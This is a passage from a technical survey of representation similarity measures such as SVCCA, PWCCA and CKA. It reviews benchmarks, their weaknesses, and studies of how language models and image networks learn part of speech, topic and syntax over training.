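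For models that differed in both seeds, no measure did well. Ding and colleagues suggest that the accuracies may vary less there than on HANS, or that it is harder to account for two sources of variation at once. For image classifiers with different seeds, the correlations with accuracy on corrupted images averaged 0.06 for both the Procrustes distance and CKA. PWCCA could not be used because the layers had more neurons than there were images.

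Even a perfect measure would score below 1 in these tests, because two models can have the same accuracy but make different mistakes. Their representations should then differ even though the accuracy difference is zero. The first three rows also use a probe on one task as the standard of comparison. A high correlation with the probe therefore shows that the measure tracks the information relevant to that task, which may be a small part of what the layer contains.

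Later studies only partly agree on which measure is best. The survey by Klabunde and colleagues describes a study in which researchers deleted neurons from image classifiers. They found that the Procrustes distance and CKA tracked the resulting changes in behaviour more closely than the CCA measures did.

### Changing the score without changing the network

A correlation across many networks does not show how closely the score tracks behaviour in a single case. In *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022) found that in many cases they could easily modify representations to change CKA while preserving what the network does. According to the survey by Klabunde and colleagues, one can even give several layers CKA scores chosen in advance with almost no effect on functional similarity.

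In the worked example from earlier sections, layer X has the neurons 10f1, 10f2 and 0.1f3. Multiplying the third neuron by 1,000 and dividing the next layer's weights on it by 1,000 doesn't change what the network computes. But CKA between the old and new versions of the layer is only 0.01, because f3 accounts for 98% of the variance in the new version and almost none in the old one. SVCCA falls to 0.5, because truncation now keeps f3 and drops one of the directions that the two versions share, while plain CCA stays at 1.

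Conversely, if we delete the third neuron, CKA between the old and new versions is within a hundred-millionth of 1. But the network's output may change completely if the next layer had a large weight on that neuron.

These manipulations are deliberate, and ordinary training need not produce anything so extreme, but milder cases do occur in practice. *Causes of Catastrophic Forgetting in Class-Incremental Semantic Segmentation* (2022) takes a network that labels the parts of a picture and compares it before and after it learned additional classes. The paper measures functional similarity by stitching, which feeds the activations of one version's early layers through a small connecting layer into the other version's later layers and tests how well the combination works. CKA and stitching both showed little change in the first four layers. In the later layers, CKA stayed fairly high with two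 methods meant to prevent forgetting, but stitching showed a severe loss of performance.

In *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* (2025), CKA also sometimes differed considerably from the similarity measured by stitching on specially generated test inputs. These inputs were generated so that one network represents them just like the original test images. If a second network represents them differently, the two networks ignore different changes to the input. The paper adds that CKA values are hard to interpret in any case, because a given number has no intuitive meaning.

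These are reasons not to treat a CKA score as a measure of behaviour. They matter less for studying how a layer arranges its inputs, because the rescaled layer in the example does arrange them differently.

### The ReSi benchmark

The tests so far each cover a handful of measures, while the ReSi benchmark compares 24 in six tests, on networks for images, graphs and text. Its language models are BERT, its variant ALBERT and SmolLM2, which has 1.7 billion parameters, all much smaller than current commercial models. Klabunde and colleagues trained them further to classify either film reviews or sentence pairs. Except in the test that compares layers, they used only the last layer, with one row per text.

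Two of the tests correlate dissimilarity with behaviour, using ten models that differ in their seeds. One uses the difference in accuracy, and the other the difference between the probabilities that two models give to each answer. In three further tests, models trained in the same way should be more alike than models trained differently:

- Random labels: for BERT, none, 75% or all of the training labels are random, so the model has to memorise them.
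- Shortcuts: an extra token before each sentence gives away the correct answer always, usually or no more often than guessing would.
- Augmentation: the training data contain different amounts of altered text.

In the last test, similarity should fall as the number of layers between two representations grows.

The table gives the results for BERT on film reviews. For the accuracy, probability and layer-distance tests, the values are rank correlations, with the sign chosen so that higher is better. For the other tests, the values measure how well the score distinguishes same-group pairs from different-group pairs. With three groups of five models, as in the tests with random labels and shortcuts, random scores would give about 0.29, and perfect separation would give 1.

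| Test | SVCCA | PWCCA | Linear CKA | Procrustes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference in accuracy | −0.08 | −0.33 | −0.06 | −0.14 |
| Difference in probabilities | 0.47 | −0.32 | 0.48 | 0.40 |
| Random labels | 0.64 | 0.27 | 0.59 | 0.49 |
| Shortcuts | 0.36 | 0.32 | 0.38 | 0.43 |
| Augmentation | 0.61 | 0.35 | 0.61 | 0.52 |
| Distance between layers | 0.64 | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.99 |

SVCCA and CKA perform almost equally well in the first five tests, and SVCCA is clearly worse only at ordering layers by distance. Across all language models and tasks, CKA ranks first of the 24 measures, while SVCCA does not stand out. For language models, Klabunde and colleagues recommend CKA or distance correlation, which compares the pairwise distances between inputs. CKA ranks lower for other kinds of network, coming eighth for images and eleventh for graphs.

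PWCCA's poor results probably come from the sample size. The film-review set has 872 sentences, and BERT's last layer has 768 neurons. Two subspaces of 768 dimensions within a space of 871 must share at least 665 directions. If no neuron is redundant, at least 665 of the 768 canonical correlations are therefore exactly 1 for any two models, and at most 103 can differ between models. Klabunde and colleagues also ran the GULP distance without its penalty on the weights, which makes it unaffected by the same transformations as CCA, and it did similarly badly in the first five tests. SVCCA avoids the problem if a few directions hold most of the variance, which is likely in the last layer of a classifier. The table is therefore weak evidence against PWCCA on larger samples, and Ding and colleagues' results with BERT were much more favourable to it.

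The expected order is open to doubt in several of these tests. Klabunde and colleagues checked that the groups of models differ in behaviour and dropped groups that were too close, but they acknowledge that two models can behave identically and still work differently inside. Similarity also need not fall steadily with the distance between layers, since a later layer may undo part of what an earlier one did.

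A measure can also pass these tests without comparing the two representations input by input. One of the 24 measures calculates the average cosine between an input's activations and the mean activations for each layer, then takes the difference between the two layers' averages. Shuffling the rows of one layer would not change the result. For BERT on film reviews, this measure scores 0.96 on the random-label test, compared with 0.59 for CKA, and 0.96 on the layer-distance test, the same as CKA.

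## Findings about layers, training runs and models

The best-known findings from SVCCA and PWCCA concern small image classifiers and recurrent language models. They date from 2017 and 2018, before anyone had tested the measures systematically. Several also hold under other measures or have support from experiments that use no similarity score. Since 2025, researchers have applied SVCCA and PWCCA to large language models, where the results are harder to reconcile.

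### The order in which layers settle

Raghu and colleagues trained a plain convolutional network and a residual network on CIFAR-10. They compared every layer at each recorded training step with every layer of the finished network. In both networks, layers reached their final representations in order from input to output, except at the very top. They saw the same order in an LSTM, a type of recurrent network, trained to predict the next word in the Penn Treebank, a standard English text collection.

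Morcos and colleagues repeated the comparison with PWCCA on LSTMs trained on the Penn Treebank and on the larger WikiText-2. Lower layers again settled first, although a lower layer in another LSTM language model was later found to settle slightly after the upper one. In a deeper LSTM, the result changed noticeably when they replaced the weighted mean of the canonical correlations with the plain mean.

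CCA's invariance could produce part of this pattern by itself. A first convolutional layer might have 64 filters, each computing a weighted sum over a patch of 3 × 3 pixels in three colours, or 27 numbers. Before any nonlinearity, 64 filters will almost always span all possible weighted sums of those 27 numbers, whether trained or untrained. With one row per patch, plain CCA between the untrained and trained layers is therefore 1. Nonlinearities and truncation lower the score, but a low layer can still start out close to its final state because it is a simple function of the input.

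Morcos and colleagues also obtained two results without this weakness by measuring cosine and Euclidean distances, which compare each neuron with itself at a later step. This makes sense within a single training run because each neuron keeps its place in the network. Both distances showed lower LSTM layers settling first, though with more noise than PWCCA.

Raghu and colleagues also proposed freeze training after seeing the pattern. They froze layers (stopped updating them) one at a time, starting from the bottom. In a convolutional network with ten layers, for example, the first would freeze after a tenth of the training time, the second after two tenths, and so on. In the residual network, they froze whole blocks of layers on the same kind of schedule. If every layer takes the same amount of computation to update, this cuts the gradient computation by about half. On average over ten runs,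 networks trained this way seemed to classify new images better than networks trained in the usual way.

The freezing results therefore show that the lower layers did not need further training. They are weaker evidence that the lower layers converged before the upper ones, because Raghu and colleagues did not report a run that froze the upper layers first, and networks this small might perform well with either order.

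Huang and colleagues applied their variant of SVCCA to checkpoints of the language model Pythia-6.9B. They compared the attention heads within each checkpoint and linked the most similar ones into a graph. In later checkpoints, the heads generally formed tighter groups, while short chains of links still connected different groups. The later checkpoints also assigned higher probability to correct answers on reasoning problems. Both trends could simply result from longer training.

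Their pruning experiment is harder to explain this way. When they removed weights from six models, sparing heads whose links stayed mostly within their own group preserved performance better than competing ways of distributing the cuts. However, they did not use the scores to compare checkpoints, so the study does not show whether lower layers settle first in a model of this size.

### Twenty-five directions out of 512

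Raghu and colleagues also used SVCCA to test how many directions in a layer a network needs to stay accurate. They trained two convolutional networks from different seeds, applied SVCCA to the same layer in both, and ranked the directions it found. They then projected the layer's output in one network onto the top few directions and measured accuracy without retraining. In a fully connected layer with 512 neurons, 25 directions gave nearly the same accuracy as the full layer.

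Keeping individual neurons, either random ones or the most active ones, was much less efficient than keeping SVCCA directions. The useful directions were spread over many neurons. Keeping the 100 neurons most important to the top 20 directions gave lower accuracy than keeping those directions, so each direction probably draws on at least five neurons on average.

This result concerns what the network can do, so it doesn't depend on whether SVCCA is a good measure of similarity. The number 25 is less surprising given that CIFAR-10 has only ten classes. If a layer is connected to the ten class scores by linear steps alone, each score is a constant plus one weighted sum of the layer's neurons, so ten directions are enough to reproduce all the scores exactly. It is more notable that comparing two seeds yielded nearly sufficient directions without using the labels or the class scores.

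A related experiment by Raghu and colleagues supports this reading. They compressed each of the top five layers of a convolutional network to 35% of its original size with hardly any loss of accuracy. The results were better when they chose directions by comparing the layers with the network's own class scores than with a network trained from a second random seed. A language model typically computes a score for each of tens of thousands of tokens, so there is no similar reason to expect 25 directions to be enough.

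Raghu and colleagues also compared the layers of a residual network trained on ImageNet with the network's score for one class at a time. Because a class score is a single column, CCA returns one correlation, between that score and the best weighted sum of the layer's neurons. This is in effect a linear probe whose target is the network's own output. The correlation rose in earlier layers for fire engines than for four dog breeds, and breeds that look alike had almost identical curves. This comparison does identify what the layer contains, because the class score has a known meaning.

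### Labels, width and learning rate

Morcos and colleagues tested whether networks that learn a general rule are more alike than networks that memorise. They trained five networks on CIFAR-10 with the true labels and five with the same set of shuffled labels. Both groups fitted their training data almost perfectly. The lower layers were equally similar in both groups, but the later layers were considerably more similar among the true-label networks. The shuffled-label networks were no more similar to each other than to the true-label networks.

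At the output, the networks within each group agreed closely on the training images because they had learned the same labels. On test images, only the true-label networks agreed. The shuffled-label networks had evidently memorised the same wrong answers in different ways.

In another experiment, they varied the number of filters per layer from a quarter to seven times the standard number and trained five networks of each size. After training, the PWCCA distance between networks of the same size fell from about 0.47 for narrow networks to 0.28 for wide ones. Before training, it fell only from 0.67 to 0.63, so most of the effect came from learning. They compared 128 randomly chosen filters from each final layer to keep the number of dimensions equal. They note that this should, if anything, exaggerate the distance between wide networks.

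Across these networks, PWCCA distance and test accuracy had a correlation of −0.96. Morcos and colleagues suggested that similarity between networks trained from different seeds might predict accuracy without any test data. But wider networks are both more accurate and more alike, so width alone could produce this correlation. Ding and colleagues also give reason for doubt, since they found near-zero correlations for image classifiers that differed only in their seeds, although they did not include PWCCA.

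The table shows how far the findings held up under the other measures in the same study.

| Finding | PWCCA | Plain CCA or SVCCA | Cosine and Euclidean distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| True-label networks are more alike in later layers | Yes | Yes, but plain CCA misses an increase in similarity in the last two layers | No |
| Wider networks are more alike | Yes | Not reported | No |
| Lower LSTM layers settle first | Yes | Plain CCA noticeably changes the result for the deeper LSTM | Yes, with more noise |

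The two failures in the last column come from distances that pair neurons by position. A neuron's position is arbitrary between seeds, so these failures are not evidence against the findings.

Morcos and colleagues trained 200 networks of the same design with different seeds and learning rates, then computed the distances between their eighth layers. The networks formed five clusters that corresponded to learning rate, and one cluster differed greatly from the others. Many networks in different clusters had similar test accuracy. An earlier study had found almost the same five groups using a method unrelated to CCA, which deleted filters cumulatively and measured how much accuracy each network retained.

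Raghu and colleagues compared a convolutional image network with a residual one and found that networks of different designs also resemble each other most in their lower layers. When two networks had the same design but different random seeds, the first and last layers were similar and the middle ones less so. The lower layers may again be similar partly because they are still simple functions of the same input.

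### Language models of different sizes and makers

In *Semantic Convergence*, Son, Rathore and colleagues (2025) compared Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, Google language models with about 2 and 9 billion parameters. They used sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite a layer's activations as a combination of a few features from a large set. Many of these features respond to a recognisable concept. For each pair of layers, they matched every feature in one model with a feature in the other that was active on the same text, then applied SVCCA to the autoencoders' weights. Each row of the data therefore represented a matched feature instead of an input, and the score measured how similarly the features were arranged in the two models.

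The SVCCA score was highest, at 0.73, between layer 14 of the smaller model and layer 19 of the larger one. Other pairs of middle layers scored between 0.64 and 0.71, and early layers scored about 0.35. Randomly matched features had average scores between 0.005 and 0.034, so the agreement is far above chance. RSA on the same matched features as SVCCA gave the same overall pattern but peaked at only 0.22.

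Middle layers are not the most alike on every measure. The average correlation between the activations of matched features was highest, at 0.70, between layer 22 of the smaller model and layer 39 of the larger one, but layer 39 had an average SVCCA score of only 0.37. Features in two layers can evidently respond to the same text without being arranged in the same way.

Son and colleagues also examined features for particular pairs of concepts. Features for nature and people scored 0.63, against 0.17 for random matches, while features for countries and people scored 0.03, against 0.13. Son and colleagues suggest that the models have similar representations only for combinations of concepts that make sense. But the first score comes from comparing layer 10 with layer 10, and the second from comparing layer 10 with layer 19, so the gap between the scores may be partly due to layer depth.

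The two Gemma models come from the same company. In *Secure Linear Alignment of Large Language Models*, Gorbett and Jana (2026) compared embedding models, which turn a whole text into one vector, from different companies, including OpenAI, Google and Cohere. Linear CKA between the models ranged from 0.595 to 0.881, and SVCCA correlations were consistently high using 64 or 128 directions per model. Gorbett and Jana fitted the directions on 10,000 texts and measured the correlations on 2,000 others. This avoids much of SVCCA's inflation on small samples, because weighted sums that match only by accident on the first set usually won't match on the second.

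They then tested whether this agreement was useful in practice. They trained a classifier on one model's embeddings, fitted a linear map from a second model's embeddings to the first's, and gave the mapped embeddings to the classifier. On film reviews, a classifier trained on Google's embeddings was right 94.5% of the time with those embeddings and 93.1% with mapped OpenAI embeddings. When sorting questions by type, a classifier trained on Cohere's embeddings was right 97.0% of the time with those embeddings and 91.2% with mapped Google embeddings.

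These maps were fitted to texts of the same kind as the test texts. Maps fitted only to unrelated text did worse. On news topics, they reached 71–86% accuracy, compared with 92–93% for a classifier trained on the full data. On question types, they reached 58–66%, compared with 95–97%. Gorbett and Jana conclude that the relation between two models is largely independent of the task, which fits the news results better than the question-type results.

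### At which depth models agree

In *Convergence Without Understanding*, Usama and Chang (2026) compared 14 language models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters on 800 problems in mathematics, science, common misconceptions and everyday situations. They took each model's activations at the last input token and divided the model at the layer where a probe could first predict better than chance whether it would answer correctly. Linear CKA between models averaged 0.875 before this point and 0.274 after it. The drop exceeded 0.40 in 89 of the 91 model pairs.

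They interpret this as a sign that the models read problems in similar ways but produce answers differently. Such a sharp drop is hard to reconcile with their CKA results, which were 0.944 in the middle layers and 0.917 in the deep ones. The embedding layer, where each token first becomes a vector, had a CKA of exactly 0.000, which they attribute to the models' different vocabularies. An exact zero could also arise if every prompt ended in the same token, because all rows would then be identical and centring would reduce them to zero.

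Gorbett and Jana reached nearly the opposite conclusion about depth. They fitted linear maps between Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3-8B and sent the mapped activations to the receiving model's output head, which turns activations into token scores. They then tested the combination on 100 multiple-choice questions. Maps between the last layers gave 70% correct answers from Qwen to Llama and 58% in the other direction. Maps between layers a quarter, half or three quarters of the way through the models gave 0%. They concluded that two models are linearly compatible only in the last one or two layers.

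The zeros are weak evidence that the middle layers don't match. An output head is trained on the last layer's output, and the experiment appears to have skipped the layers between the middle layers and the head. If so, it could have failed even with a perfect match, because a model's head can't work directly with the output of its own middle layers.

The good results for the last layers are also compatible with a low CKA there. Differences in the strength of shared directions lower CKA, but a linear map can correct them.

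### Similarity before training and on failed problems

The models in Usama and Chang's study were more alike before training than after it. Average CKA was 0.864 for randomly initialised models and 0.612 for trained ones, and nearest-neighbour overlap was 0.592 and 0.435 respectively. Even a random network tends to give similar activations to texts that share many words, so the same texts can be neighbours in two models before any training. A high score between two trained models therefore doesn't by itself show that training made them similar.

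Usama and Chang's result seems to contradict that of Morcos and colleagues, whose image networks became more alike during training. But Morcos and colleagues used PWCCA on networks that shared one design and training set, while Usama and Chang used CKA on models that differed in design, size and training data.

In a further analysis, Usama and Chang grouped the problems by how many of the 14 models solved them. They expected the models to be most alike where they succeeded, but found the reverse:

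| Measure | Hard problems (solved by 0–4 models) | Easy problems (solved by 10–14 models) |
|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.897 | 0.830 |
| SVCCA | 0.847 | 0.793 |
| Nearest-neighbour overlap | 0.645 | 0.584 |

The absolute values of CKA and SVCCA mean little here, because there were only 201 hard and 224 easy problems. Without debiasing, CKA between two unrelated layers of 2,048 dimensions would be about 0.9 on samples of this size if the variance were evenly spread. Real layers concentrate their variance in fewer directions, so their chance level is lower, but it could still be substantial. Unrelated layers would also get an SVCCA score of about 0.64 on 201 problems if SVCCA kept 100 directions per layer.

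The difference between hard and easy problems is more credible than the values themselves. Neighbour overlap, which has a chance level of at most 0.05, ranks the two groups in the same order. Usama and Chang also tested four models without instruction training, the stage that teaches a model to follow requests. CKA was 0.962 on the 173 problems that all four failed and 0.827 on the 100 that all four solved. Smaller samples raise CKA, so sample size alone would have produced a higher score on the solved problems.

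The pattern varied by subject. In the main group of models, CKA was higher on hard problems by 0.110 in science and 0.084 for common misconceptions, but by only 0.007 for everyday situations. In mathematics, it was lower on hard problems by 0.122. Usama and Chang suggest that arithmetic allows few correct methods, so models that succeed must work alike, but they acknowledge that they proposed this explanation after seeing the result and that it needs separate testing.

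The researchers also tested whether the models use the information they share. A probe trained to predict one model's correct answers was right 66% of the time when applied to another model, compared with 62.9% for always guessing the more common outcome. Removing the directions the probe relied on changed 1.5% of the answers, or 5.5% on a larger set of problems. The researchers concluded that the shared information about correctness has little effect on what the models answer. But a probe that beats guessing by only three percentage points may have captured little of that information, so removing its directions is a weak test of whether the models use it.

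The study claims more broadly that the models have similar representations but reason differently. It did not compare the steps the models took to reach their answers, so its evidence for different reasoning is indirect. That evidence is mainly the low CKA in the later layers, which could also reflect differences in how strongly the models represent the same directions.

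## Comparing a language model with a tagger

A similarity score does not show what two networks have in common, so it is easier to interpret when one of them has learned a single, known task. Saphra and Lopez (2019), in *Understanding Learning Dynamics Of Language Models with SVCCA*, used this idea to study the order in which a language model learns about grammar, meaning and topic. Throughout the model's training, they compared it with taggers, networks trained from scratch to predict a linguistic label for each word.

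### The language model and the taggers

The language model was an LSTM with two recurrent layers. Saphra and Lopez trained it to predict the next word on 227 million tokens of Wikipedia text. Training lasted 50 epochs (passes through the text), and they compared the model with the taggers epoch by epoch. Each tagger was an LSTM with one recurrent layer and learned one set of labels:

- Part of speech, either in a coarse set or in the finer set of the Penn Treebank, which for example separates singular from plural nouns.
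- Semantic tags, again coarse or fine, which describe what a word contributes to the meaning of a sentence, such as naming a person.
- Topic, meaning the article that the text came from.

In the main experiment, the taggers predicted the label of the next word from the words so far, which is close to the language model's own task. SVCCA then compared the language model's embedding and recurrent layers with the same type of layer in the tagger.

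This method requires labels only for training the tagger, because the score can be computed by running both networks on unlabeled text. For example, the semantic taggers were trained on the Groningen Meaning Bank, an annotated collection, but Saphra and Lopez could compare them with the language model on Wikipedia text without semantic annotations. When they repeated the comparison on text from the Meaning Bank, the scores were generally higher, but the curves had similar shapes.

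### Two reference points

Saphra and Lopez also trained a second language model that differed from the first only in its random seed. Its similarity to the first reached only about 0.64. A tagger learns a different task, so one would normally expect it to be no more similar to the first model than that.

But 0.64 is not a strict upper limit, because SVCCA averages the correlations, and there are as many of them as there are directions in the smaller of the two truncated layers. Suppose one tagger has ten directions after truncation, each with a correlation of 0.8 with the language model, so it scores 0.8. Another tagger has the same ten directions and 90 more, each with a correlation of 0.3. It scores only 0.35, although it shares more with the language model. A layer that distinguishes a dozen parts of speech probably needs fewer directions than one that recognises many articles, so the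 number of directions could explain some of the differences between taggers' scores.

The other reference point was a set of taggers trained on randomly shuffled labels. These taggers could not learn how words relate to their labels, but they still scored above zero. The language model and the tagger read the same text, and even a network without useful training responds differently to different words and retains traces of recent ones. A tagger's score is therefore hard to interpret without the score of its shuffled counterpart.

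### Part of speech early, topic late

The part-of-speech tagger was the most similar to the language model, and its score settled early. The topic tagger was the least similar, and its score took the longest to settle. Saphra and Lopez concluded that the model learns part of speech before topic.

The topic tagger also scored below its shuffled counterpart. This may be because the article stays the same from one word to the next, so a topic tagger can ignore much of what changes between words, while a language model has to track those changes. A tagger trained on shuffled labels cannot specialise in this way and may keep a more general response to the words. Whatever the reason, a score below the baseline is weak evidence that the language model represents topic as the tagger does, so the claim that it learns topic late depends entirely on the shape of the curve.

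During training, the model's recurrent layers became more similar to those of the taggers, while its embedding layer became less similar. A 2018 preprint of the paper suggests an explanation based on a theory that networks first retain as much information as possible about their input, then discard what is irrelevant to their task. On this theory, the two networks would start out similar because they receive the same input, then diverge as each specialises. The embedding scores need particular caution because every occurrence of a word has the same embedding, and repeated rows inflate the score.

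The ranking of the tags depended on which word the taggers labelled. When Saphra and Lopez used taggers that label the current word instead of the next, the coarse part-of-speech tagger became much less similar to the language model in every layer. The taggers trained on the Meaning Bank often became slightly more similar, and the fine-grained part-of-speech tagger was the most similar to the model's recurrent layers. The coarse tagger may therefore have scored high in the main experiment largely because it and the language model both had to anticipate the next word. The curves over training kept similar shapes, so the evidence about timing depends less on this choice than the ranking does.

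The preprint considers two explanations for why part of speech is learned first. The model could need syntax before it can learn about meaning. Or part of speech could be such a frequent and useful cue that it slows the learning of rarer, more ambiguous ones. Other researchers had seen this second effect, called gradient starvation, in image classifiers. When they brightened images according to their class, the network learned the brightness and was slow to learn what the objects looked like. The comparison with taggers cannot separate the two explanations, because both predict the same order. Saphra and Lopez proposed training language models while suppressing particular linguistic information to see what happens to the rest.

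### The flat probe curves

Saphra and Lopez also trained probes on the language model at each epoch. Probe accuracy stayed nearly flat over training, while the SVCCA scores clearly changed. They concluded that probes are unsuited to studying learning dynamics, and in the preprint they recommend comparing models with separately trained taggers instead.

They had two further arguments for using SVCCA with a tagger instead of probes. First, it takes less time, because a single tagger can be used for all checkpoints, while a probe has to be retrained for every layer at every epoch. The SVCCA experiments took hours and the probes took days. Second, a probe's design affects its accuracy. If a simple probe can predict part of speech from a recurrent layer but not from the embedding layer, the information may depend on context, or the embedding layer may store it in a form that only a recurrent layer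 can use.

However, the flat curve itself may have been correct. The first measurement came after a full epoch, when the model had processed 227 million tokens. If the model had learned most of what the probe could detect by then, accuracy could not have risen much further.

A later study of BERT makes this likely. In *Subspace Chronicles*, Müller-Eberstein, van der Goot and colleagues (2023) trained linear probes for nine tasks on 58 checkpoints from each of five seeds. Half of the checkpoints come from the first 20,000 of two million training steps, because initial tests had shown that performance on many tasks was already close to its final level by then. They measured performance by F1, which combines how many of a label's instances the probe finds with how often it is right when it assigns that label. For part of speech, F1 passed 90% of its final value within about 10,000 steps. By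 that point, BERT had processed about 133 million tokens, equal to 59% of one epoch in Saphra and Lopez's experiment. F1 for part of speech was above 60% even before training, probably because the probe could memorise the random but fixed vector of each common word.

BERT and an LSTM may learn at different paces, and token counts are only a rough way to compare their training because models update their weights after different numbers of tokens. Still, probing of the LSTM would probably have had to start well within the first epoch to catch the rise.

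Accuracy nevertheless misses some later changes. Müller-Eberstein and colleagues also computed the codelength, which is the number of bits needed to transmit the labels to someone who already has the representations, including the bits that describe the probe. A short codelength means that a simple probe can predict the labels well. For part of speech, codelength kept falling after F1 had levelled off, and the directions that the probe used kept changing.

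Accuracy can therefore stay flat while the SVCCA score changes, because the model can make part of speech available early and then keep changing how it represents that information. This supports Saphra and Lopez's view that accuracy is a poor measure of late training. It does not justify abandoning probes, since codelength, which also comes from a probe, did detect the later changes.

### Later evidence on the order of learning

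Later studies confirm that language models learn part of speech early, but they don't confirm that models learn it before topic. Müller-Eberstein and colleagues found that BERT reached 90% of its final F1 on topic within the first 10,000 steps, as it did on part of speech.

The two studies define topic differently. Saphra and Lopez's tagger had to identify the source article, while the BERT probes had to assign messages to one of 20 internet newsgroups. A few telltale words are often enough to identify the newsgroup. Late in training, the topic information also moved to BERT's lower layers, which fits a task that depends mainly on vocabulary. The methods differ too, because a probe can rely on a few directions that hardly affect an SVCCA score. The disagreement means that "part of speech before topic" is not a general rule, but Saphra and Lopez may still be right about their own model.

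Not all syntax is learned early, either. Probes for grammatical relations between words, such as which word is the subject of a verb, improved most between 1,000 and 10,000 steps but reached 90% of their final F1 only at around 100,000. Relations between clauses took longer than most others. Probes for most parts of speech stopped improving after 10,000 steps, but nouns continued to improve, as did the recognition of names of people and organisations. Müller-Eberstein and colleagues attribute these late gains to knowledge of the world, since new nouns and names keep appearing during training but few new pronouns do. Probes for sentiment and for inference between sentences improved again after 100,000 steps.

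According to their review of earlier work, studies of two other Transformers, ALBERT and RoBERTa, also found that performance improves faster on syntactic tasks than on tasks that require world knowledge or reasoning. The RoBERTa study, *Probing Across Time* (2021), trained the model from scratch to save checkpoints along the way, and used probes with few or no trainable parameters so that success would reflect what the model, rather than the probe, had learned.

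Müller-Eberstein and colleagues compared the probes' weights to find out which tasks share information. They could not use SVCCA because their tasks came from different texts, so the rows did not correspond. Each probe has one list of weights per label, and these lists span a subspace of the layer's neurons. If the columns of Q_A are perpendicular unit vectors that span one such subspace, and the columns of Q_B do the same for another, the singular values of Q_AᵀQ_B are the cosines of the angles between the two subspaces. This is the last step of CCA, with neurons in place of inputs. The subspaces for part of speech and grammatical relations were close together. Related tasks overlapped more during the period of fast learning than before or after it.

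This measure only works within one training run. The angles between seeds were always above 80°, which Müller-Eberstein and colleagues take as a sign that the starting point strongly affects a model's representations. But neurons in different seeds do not correspond, so we should expect large angles even if both models represent the same things. Two unrelated ten-dimensional subspaces in a layer of 768 neurons would typically be about 84° apart.

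Crosscoders give a more detailed picture of how syntax develops. A crosscoder is a sparse autoencoder that learns one set of features for several checkpoints at once, so one can follow the same feature through training. In *Crosscoding Through Time*, Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025) used this method to study agreement between subject and verb, as in "the keys are". In Pythia-1B, a language model with a billion parameters and many public checkpoints, accuracy rose from about 50%, the level of guessing, to over 90% between 128 million and 4 billion training tokens. The model learned agreement with irregular plurals such as "women" at around 1 billion tokens, and harder cases, with a distracting clause between subject and verb, by 4 billion.

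For each feature in the middle layer, Bayazit and colleagues estimated how much the model's preference for the correct verb would change if they switched the feature off. They then divided the effect at each checkpoint by the sum over all the checkpoints compared to get that checkpoint's share. A feature that detects plural nouns for people, such as "students", has shares of 0.02 at 1 billion tokens, 0.68 at 4 billion and 0.30 at 286 billion, so it became important only after the 1-billion-token checkpoint.

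At 1 billion tokens, many important features responded to specific word pieces, such as "-ans" in any context. More abstract features took over later. Those for prepositions and for nouns derived from verbs became important between 4 billion and 286 billion tokens, although accuracy hardly changed. In OLMo-1B, another open model, accuracy mostly levelled off after 33 billion tokens, while the activations continued to change up to 3 trillion.

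A model can therefore get agreement right early by relying partly on particular words, and acquire more general grammatical categories later. So tests of correct behaviour can detect syntax earlier than tests for abstract representations. The descriptions of individual features are less certain than the overall trend because people assigned them by reading examples. The estimates of each feature's effect also rely on an approximation.

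Two studies from 2026 compare how models learn word form and meaning. In *Tracing Morphology, Semantics, and Divergence in Language Acquisition*, Shirin Abkenar, Fu and colleagues (2026) tested whether models prefer correct word forms, such as "books" over "book" after "I love". In the Pythia models, this preference began to grow before about 100 million tokens and levelled off between 1 and 10 billion, when the models preferred the correct form by a factor of roughly 30 to 35. To track meaning, they measured the cosine similarity between a word's embedding at each checkpoint and its final embedding. Embeddings began to approach their final state only well after 1 billion tokens and settled after 100 billion. They conclude that models master word forms before meaning.

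This comparison tests form by what the model does, but tests meaning by whether a vector has stopped changing. A vector can encode a word's meaning long before it stops changing, just as BERT's representation of part of speech continued to change after the probe's performance had levelled off. Grammar might also appear to be learned late if it were tested by whether vectors had stopped changing.

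*Language Models Learn Constructional Semantics, Not To Mention Syntax* (2026) avoids this problem by using accuracy to measure both form and meaning. It tested expressions like the one in its title, where "not to mention" links two contrasted items. Pythia-12B, tested at 19 checkpoints, learned the form of these constructions before their meaning. Its accuracy on meaning rose gradually, as did its accuracy on a separate test of world knowledge. The Ettin models, another family, gave broadly similar but noisier results. This is better evidence that models learn form before meaning, but it covers only one type of construction, and the questions about meaning may have been harder.

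The order of learning also seems fairly stable. *Logic Before Language* (2026) summarises earlier work as showing that language models acquire skills along broadly similar paths across seeds, model families and training data.

### Comparing sentences with syntax trees

One can also give one side of a comparison a known meaning by building it directly from annotations instead of training a tagger. *Correlating neural and symbolic representations of language* (Chrupała and Alishahi, 2019) does this with syntax trees. A tree does not fit easily into a matrix with one column per neuron, but RSA requires only a similarity between each pair of inputs, which one can also compute for trees.

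For the similarity between trees, they used a tree kernel, which counts the fragments that two trees share. A fragment is a connected part of a tree that never splits up the direct parts of a phrase. Chrupała and Alishahi first replaced all words with a placeholder, so that only structure counts. The noun phrase "the apple" then consists of a determiner and a noun, and it has six fragments: the determiner with its placeholder, the noun with its placeholder, and the phrase as a whole with either, both or neither of the placeholders filled in. "The red apple" has eleven. The two phrases share only two, the determiner and the noun, because the phrases themselves have different parts. Dividing by the geometric mean of the two totals gives a similarity of

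2 / √(6 · 11) = 0.25

A discount factor λ reduces the weight of larger fragments. With λ = 1, all fragments count equally. With λ = 0.5, the two phrases have a similarity of 0.38. λ = 1 is therefore stricter, because it depends more on large matching structures.

They also developed a variant that works more like a probe. It describes each sentence by its similarities to 200 reference sentences, first using the network and then using the trees, and tests how well a linear regression predicts the second description from the first. While RSA measures how closely the network's overall arrangement of sentences resembles that of the trees, the regression tests whether the tree similarities can be recovered from the network's, even if the network also represents much else.

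The networks were the 24-layer version of BERT and Infersent, an LSTM trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The data were 2,002 English sentences with hand-annotated trees. The table gives the correlations.

| Encoder | RSA, λ = 0.5 | RSA, λ = 1 | Regression, λ = 0.5 | Regression, λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word counts only | 0.18 | −0.01 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| Infersent, untrained | 0.24 | 0.00 | 0.51 | 0.48 |
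| BERT, untrained, best layer | 0.14 | −0.07 | 0.53 | 0.52 |
| Infersent, trained | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.71 | 0.59 |
| BERT, trained, last layer | 0.16 | 0.03 | 0.59 | 0.53 |
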